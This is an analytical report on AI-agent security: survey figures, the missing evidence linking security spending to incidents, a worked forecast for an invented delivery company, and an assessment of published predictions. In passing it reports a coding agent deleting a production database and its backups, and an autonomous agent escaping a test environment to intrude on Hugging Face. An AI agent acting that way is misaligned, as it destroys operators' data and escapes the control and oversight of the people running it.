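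Some sources that cite Gravitee give different numbers. No-Code IRL's *54% of Enterprises Have Already Had an AI Agent Security Incident* attributes the 54 percent figure to Gravitee, combining 18 percent with confirmed incidents and 36 percent with near misses. Those numbers appear to come from a much smaller VentureBeat survey.

ServiceNow and Gravitee both happen to report 88 percent, but these are separate results, so ServiceNow's doesn't confirm Gravitee's. Arkose also reports an unrelated 88 percent, which is the share of leaders who expect to have defined or advanced governance frameworks for agents within three years.

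Gravitee's own figure had fallen by two-fifths, to 52 percent, by November. This doesn't show that incidents fell by as much, because DIGIT describes the 52 percent as organizations that had *experienced* an incident, and leaving out suspected incidents could account for much of the drop. Over the same months, companies were adding agents, and the share that felt very prepared for an agent incident fell from 47 to 29 percent.

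### What a study of spending and later incidents would need

None of these surveys links a company's spending on agent security to its own later incidents. BCG's comes closest. It found that significant harm from AI-related threats was less common among 18 respondents with seven or more active AI security controls than among 26 with three or fewer. The largest gap for any one threat was 24 percent in the first group against 46 percent in the second. With groups this small, the margin of error on that 22-point gap is about 27 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

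The "active" controls also seem to include pilots. Among the 70 people who answered BCG's question about controls, only 23 percent had agent monitoring and logging in use, and another 37 percent were piloting them. Because BCG asked about controls and harm at the same time, its comparison can't rule out reverse causality or differences in how well the companies were run.

A better study would follow the same companies for several years and record the following at least every quarter, since agents change so quickly:

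- the number of agents, and which systems each can change
- spending on securing those agents, including a share of general-purpose tools but not AI used for defense
- the share of agents that each control covers
- the date, cause and cost of each incident, and how the company discovered it.

Researchers could then test whether spending in one quarter predicts incidents in the next, among companies with similar exposure and similar past incidents. System records would be more reliable than managers' answers for the first and third items. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) describes such data from the security company Orca, covering AI software and agent deployments at more than 1,200 organizations. Researchers would still have to match records like these with budgets and incidents.

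The sample would also have to be large. Suppose 29 percent of companies with low spending have a harmful agent incident in a year, and higher spending reduces this by three-tenths, to about 20 percent. Researchers would need about 380 companies in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. For a more serious incident that affects 5 percent of companies with low spending, they would need about 2,800 in each group to detect the same proportional reduction.

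Even a large panel would mainly show whether spending predicts incidents. To estimate how spending affects incidents, researchers would also need an instrumental variable. Company ownership may be a poor instrument. Although IANS found that 71 percent of venture-backed companies had raised their security budgets, compared with 52 percent of publicly listed ones, venture-backed companies may also deploy agents faster and give them wider access, which would affect incidents regardless of security spending. A supplier could create a much better instrument by offering free monitoring to randomly chosen customers.

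## A forecast worked through for a company deploying agents

No study links spending on agent security with later incidents, so a forecaster in December 2026 has to combine rough survey figures with judgment. This example uses an invented delivery company that runs 400 AI agents, 70 of which can move money or change customer records. The company has just created a dedicated budget for agent security. Every number in the example is invented, including the thresholds, likelihood ratios and probabilities, except the survey result behind the base rate.

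### Two questions an auditor can settle

The forecaster asks about an incident and about a control:

- Incident question: Will one of the company's production agents cause a material incident between January 1 and December 31, 2027?
- Access question: On December 31, 2027, will the company enforce access limits on all of its production agents?

People could argue about either answer unless the forecaster defines the terms in advance.

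| Term | Definition (all thresholds invented) |
|---|---|
| AI agent | An AI system that takes actions in software on its own, using access the company granted, whether the company built it or bought it |
| Cause | The agent's own action did the damage. It still counts if an outsider tricked the agent, but not if a person approved the action |
| Material incident | At least $500,000 in direct costs, disclosure of at least 1,000 people's personal data, or eight hours without customer service |
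| Production | Deployed to work with live systems or data, not running in a test |
| Enforced access limits | Software blocks the agent from everything outside a written list of permissions. A policy or a log is not enough |
| All | Every production agent that the auditor can find, including any missing from the company's inventory |

An outside auditor, whom the forecaster names in advance, decides both answers by March 31, 2028, using system logs and the company's accounts.

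The rule about human approval comes from a question on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. In that question, *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?*, buggy code counts only if the agent deployed it without a person's approval. The question's creator added the rule after a user asked about a billion-dollar bug.

To answer the access question, the auditor also has to be able to tell which agent did what. A companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists ten principles for managing agent risk. The first three are least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task needs), traceable identity and auditability.

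Real events are a good test of the wording. Mills (2026), in *Enterprise AI Agents Expand Despite Security Risks*, describes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds in April 2026. That incident would count if the damage passed one of the thresholds. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that it had found an autonomous agent inside its systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* attributes the intrusion to OpenAI models. The intrusion would not count as Hugging Face's incident, because Hugging Face did not run the agent. It would not count for the agent's operator either, because Mills reports that the agent had escaped from a test environment, so it was not a production agent. A forecaster who wants to include escapes from tests has to change the definition before the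 year starts.

A public list of incidents would be a poor substitute for the auditor. For example, the OECD's AI incident monitor includes an entry, *Gartner Warns of Rising Security Incidents in Generative AI Applications by 2028* (2026), that describes a prediction rather than an event.

### From the base rate to 20 percent

The closest available base rate is EMA's figure of 29 percent for out-of-scope agent actions with measurable impact. Many of those impacts probably cost far less than $500,000. The forecaster guesses that half would be material, which gives about 15 percent.

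The next adjustment is for exposure. Suppose a typical company in the survey has 50 agents that can move money or change important records. The delivery company has 70, or 1.4 times as many. If each of these agents adds the same independent risk, the chance of getting through the year without an incident is 0.85^1.4, or about 0.80, so the chance of an incident is about 20 percent.

The total of 400 agents would be a worse measure of exposure, because most of them can't do much damage.

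### Updating on the budget and the audit

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20 percent chance means odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The updated odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. The updated probability is the updated odds divided by one plus the updated odds.

The forecaster gives the dedicated budget a likelihood ratio of 0.8:

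0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and 0.20/1.20 ≈ 17 percent.

An audit then confirms that access limits work on all 70 high-access agents. The forecaster gives this a ratio of 0.4 and applies it to the original odds:

0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, and 0.10/1.10 ≈ 9 percent.

Multiplying by both ratios would count the same evidence twice, because the budget paid for the access limits. The result would be odds of 0.08 and a forecast of about 7 percent. The table shows the overlap between the budget and the access limits among 1,000 invented companies with the same exposure.

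| | Companies | With a material incident | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget and audited access limits | 264 | 24 | 9% |
| Budget but no audited limits | 276 | 66 | 24% |
| No dedicated budget | 460 | 110 | 24% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

Both likelihood ratios come from this table. Of the 200 companies with an incident, 45 percent had a budget, compared with 56 percent of the other 800, so the ratio for having a budget is 45/56, or about 0.8. For audited limits, the shares were 12 and 30 percent, so the ratio is 0.4.

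The budget moves the forecast less because about half of the companies that have one never turned it into audited limits, and those companies are no safer than companies without a budget. Once the forecaster knows that the limits work, the budget adds no further information. If the audit had found no working limits, the forecast should have risen to 24 percent, despite the budget.

Real budgets also pay for monitoring and training, so the overlap may be only partial, and the right answer could be between 7 and 9 percent. The uncertainty about the 0.4 ratio matters more. In the table, companies with audited limits have 62 percent less risk than the rest. Marsh estimated a smaller reduction for conventional controls, as did Gandal and colleagues, while the rough comparison from IBM's figures implies a larger one for AI access controls. With a ratio of 0.7 instead of 0.4, the forecast would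 be 15 percent.

### If the budget followed an incident

Now suppose the company created the budget because one of its agents had already caused a material incident. The forecaster gives the past incident a ratio of 2, since it suggests exposure or poor management that the agent count doesn't capture. Together with the budget's 0.8, the ratio is 1.6:

0.25 × 1.6 = 0.40, and 0.40/1.40 ≈ 29 percent.

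News of the budget raised the forecast from 20 to 29 percent, even though the spending may reduce risk. If the audit then confirms the access limits, its factor of 0.4 replaces the budget's 0.8. The odds become 0.25 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the forecast falls to 17 percent, compared with 9 percent in the original case with the same budget and audit.

The ratio of 2 would be too high if missing access limits had caused the earlier incident, because the company would then have fixed the main problem.

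### When all the agents could have limits

The company already enforces limits on 160 of its 400 agents, including the 70 with high access. It has decided to launch every new agent with limits, so only 240 older agents still need them. The budget pays for three engineers, who can each set up and test limits on eight agents a month, starting in January 2027.

| Assumption (all invented) | Calculation | Date of full coverage |
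|---|---|---|
| All three engineers start on time | 240/(3 × 8) = 10 months | End of October 2027 |
| One post stays empty | 240/(2 × 8) = 15 months | End of March 2028 |
| The company's past safeguard lag continues | 1 year × log₂(400/160) ≈ 16 months | Late April 2028 |
| Some agents depend on an old database that can't enforce separate permissions | Replacement planned for December 2028 | End of 2028 or later |

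The safeguard lag helps check the company's plan because it is based on what the company has already done. Today 40 percent of its agents have limits. The number of agents doubled over the past year, and at that rate the company had that many agents in total about 16 months ago, so its safeguards are about 16 months behind its deployments.

Only the first date meets the deadline. The forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that all three engineers start on time and the database causes no trouble. She estimates the chance of finishing by December 2027 at 80 percent in that case and 5 percent otherwise. The overall forecast is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 5, or about 28 percent.

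The budget would be the same in all four rows, so staffing and progress are more informative. By the end of June, three engineers should have covered 144 of the older agents, while two should have covered only 96.

The answer also depends heavily on the word "all" in the question. With two engineers, 48 older agents would still lack limits at the deadline. If the company had grown to 600 agents by then, 92 percent of them would have limits. The answer would be no, but it would have been yes if the question had required only 90 percent.

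### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who always forecasts 50 percent scores 0.25.

| Forecast for the incident question | Score if there is no incident | Score if there is an incident |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (budget and audited limits) | 0.09² = 0.008 | 0.91² = 0.828 |
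| 17% (budget only) | 0.17² = 0.029 | 0.83² = 0.689 |
| 20% (no evidence about security) | 0.20² = 0.040 | 0.80² = 0.640 |

If the company has an incident, the forecaster who had no evidence about its security gets the best score of the three, so the outcome at one company can't show which method is better.

Averaging scores over many companies can show how much each kind of evidence improves a forecast. Among the 1,000 invented companies, a forecaster who gave every company 20 percent would average 0.160. Using only the budget, with forecasts of 17 or 24 percent, would lower the average to 0.159, and using only the audited limits, with forecasts of 9 or 24 percent, would lower it to 0.156. The limits improve the score more than three times as much as the budget does, but both improvements are small because most companies have no incident, whatever their budget or limits.

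### How many companies a test would need

To find out whether budgets really carry this signal, researchers could compare incident rates at companies with and without one. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of companies needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates. With 16.7 and 23.9 percent, this is 7.84 × 0.321/0.00525, or about 480 companies in each group. To compare companies with and without audited limits (9.1 and 23.9 percent), researchers would need only about 95 in each.

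The test would be harder if some companies created their budgets in response to an incident. Suppose a fifth of the companies with a budget did so, and had a 29 percent chance of another incident. The average chance for companies with a budget would rise to about 19 percent, and researchers would need about 1,100 companies in each group. BCG's comparison of controls and harm had only 44 respondents in total.

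### Published predictions and how they turned out

Research firms that advise technology buyers publish many predictions about agents, but few are precise enough to score this way. Gartner's most repeated prediction about agents is that they will be involved in 25 percent of breaches by 2028, but its wording has changed.

The predicted share of enterprise breaches stayed at a quarter across three versions of the forecast, but the description of those breaches changed. In 2024 the forecast covered abuse of AI agents by outsiders and malicious insiders (Intelligent CXO, *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back to*, 2024). In June 2026 it covered breaches that pass through "agent-based attack surfaces" because of poor machine identities and missing policy controls (Gartner, 2026). By October it covered agent abuse again, now due to unmanaged privileges and outdated credentials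 (Gibson, *These are Gartner’s top strategic technology trends for 2027*, 2026). An attack through a badly configured agent might fit one version but not another.

It is also a share of breaches, not of companies. If 10 percent of companies had one breach each in a year, 25 percent of those breaches would affect only 2.5 percent of all companies.

Another prediction, from Gartner (2026), is that 25 percent of companies' generative AI applications will have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9 percent in 2025. If applications were independent, a company with ten of them would then have a 94 percent chance that at least one had five or more minor incidents in a year. That probability would be almost useless for forecasting a material incident.

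Gartner expects more than half of enterprises to use dedicated AI security platforms by 2028, according to Security Point Break's *AI Apps Will Consume 50% More Incident Response Time by 2028* (2026). This prediction would be easier to check than the breach predictions, but it wouldn't show how many agents the platforms cover.

Some of Forrester's predictions can now be checked. Its *Predictions 2024* forecast that people would publicly blame at least three data breaches on AI-generated code. Its review, *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2024?*, covers only some of that year's predictions, so it can't provide an overall success rate.

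Forrester also predicted that three out of four companies building ambitious agent systems on their own in 2025 would fail. Its *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* counts this prediction as correct. The evidence is an MIT report that 95 percent of organizations investing in generative AI were getting no return, plus Forrester's own estimate that investments in agents were doing about as badly. Neither figure measures how many companies built their own agent systems and failed.

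Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecast that an agent deployment would cause a public breach and lead to employee dismissals by December 31, 2026. A July 2026 Forrester webinar, also titled *Predictions 2026*, reviewed progress on the year's security predictions, but it was open only to clients or people who paid $300.

One such breach anywhere in the world would be enough. If 10,000 companies each had a 1 in 2,000 chance, the chance of at least one breach would be over 99 percent, so the condition about dismissals is probably harder to meet. *In 2027, AI could account for 20% of all business tech spend* (Gibson, 2026) reports a Forrester prediction of the same form for 2027, that a bug in AI-generated code will cause a global outage across several industries. The delivery company could learn little about its own risk from either prediction.

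Forecasting platforms give probabilities and usually state how they will settle a question. Manifold's question about serious damage resolves yes only if a company worth over $10 billion loses more than $1 billion, goes bankrupt or loses half its market value because of its own agent. Its seven traders put the chance at 21 percent. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* requires only $100 million in damage from any AI system that escapes control, and it stood at 22 percent. Both questions run until the end of December, and most events that met the stricter conditions would also meet the looser ones, so the second probability should have been clearly higher than the first.

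A question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative came due on July 1, 2026, to be settled using credible news and government reports. It was about attackers' use of AI, so its result wouldn't provide a base rate for a company's own agents.

Research firms mostly grade their own predictions. Computerworld reports that in 1997 Gartner reviewed 400 of its planning assumptions from 1992 and rated 71 percent of them accurate. A Forrester analyst told Tech Monitor that the firm reviews its predictions every year. A hit rate shows little unless we know how hard the predictions were, since anyone can reach 71 percent by predicting likely events. Some predictions can't fail, such as the credit bureau Experian's statement that AI agents "may overtake human error" as the leading cause of data breaches (Insurance Journal, 2026).

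None of these predictions appears to use security spending as evidence about later incidents or controls. When they mention spending, it is usually what they are trying to predict. For example, Gartner (2025) predicts that guardian agents, which monitor or block other agents, will make up 10 to 15 percent of the market for AI agents by 2030. Even if this is correct, it won't show whether the companies that bought them had fewer incidents.
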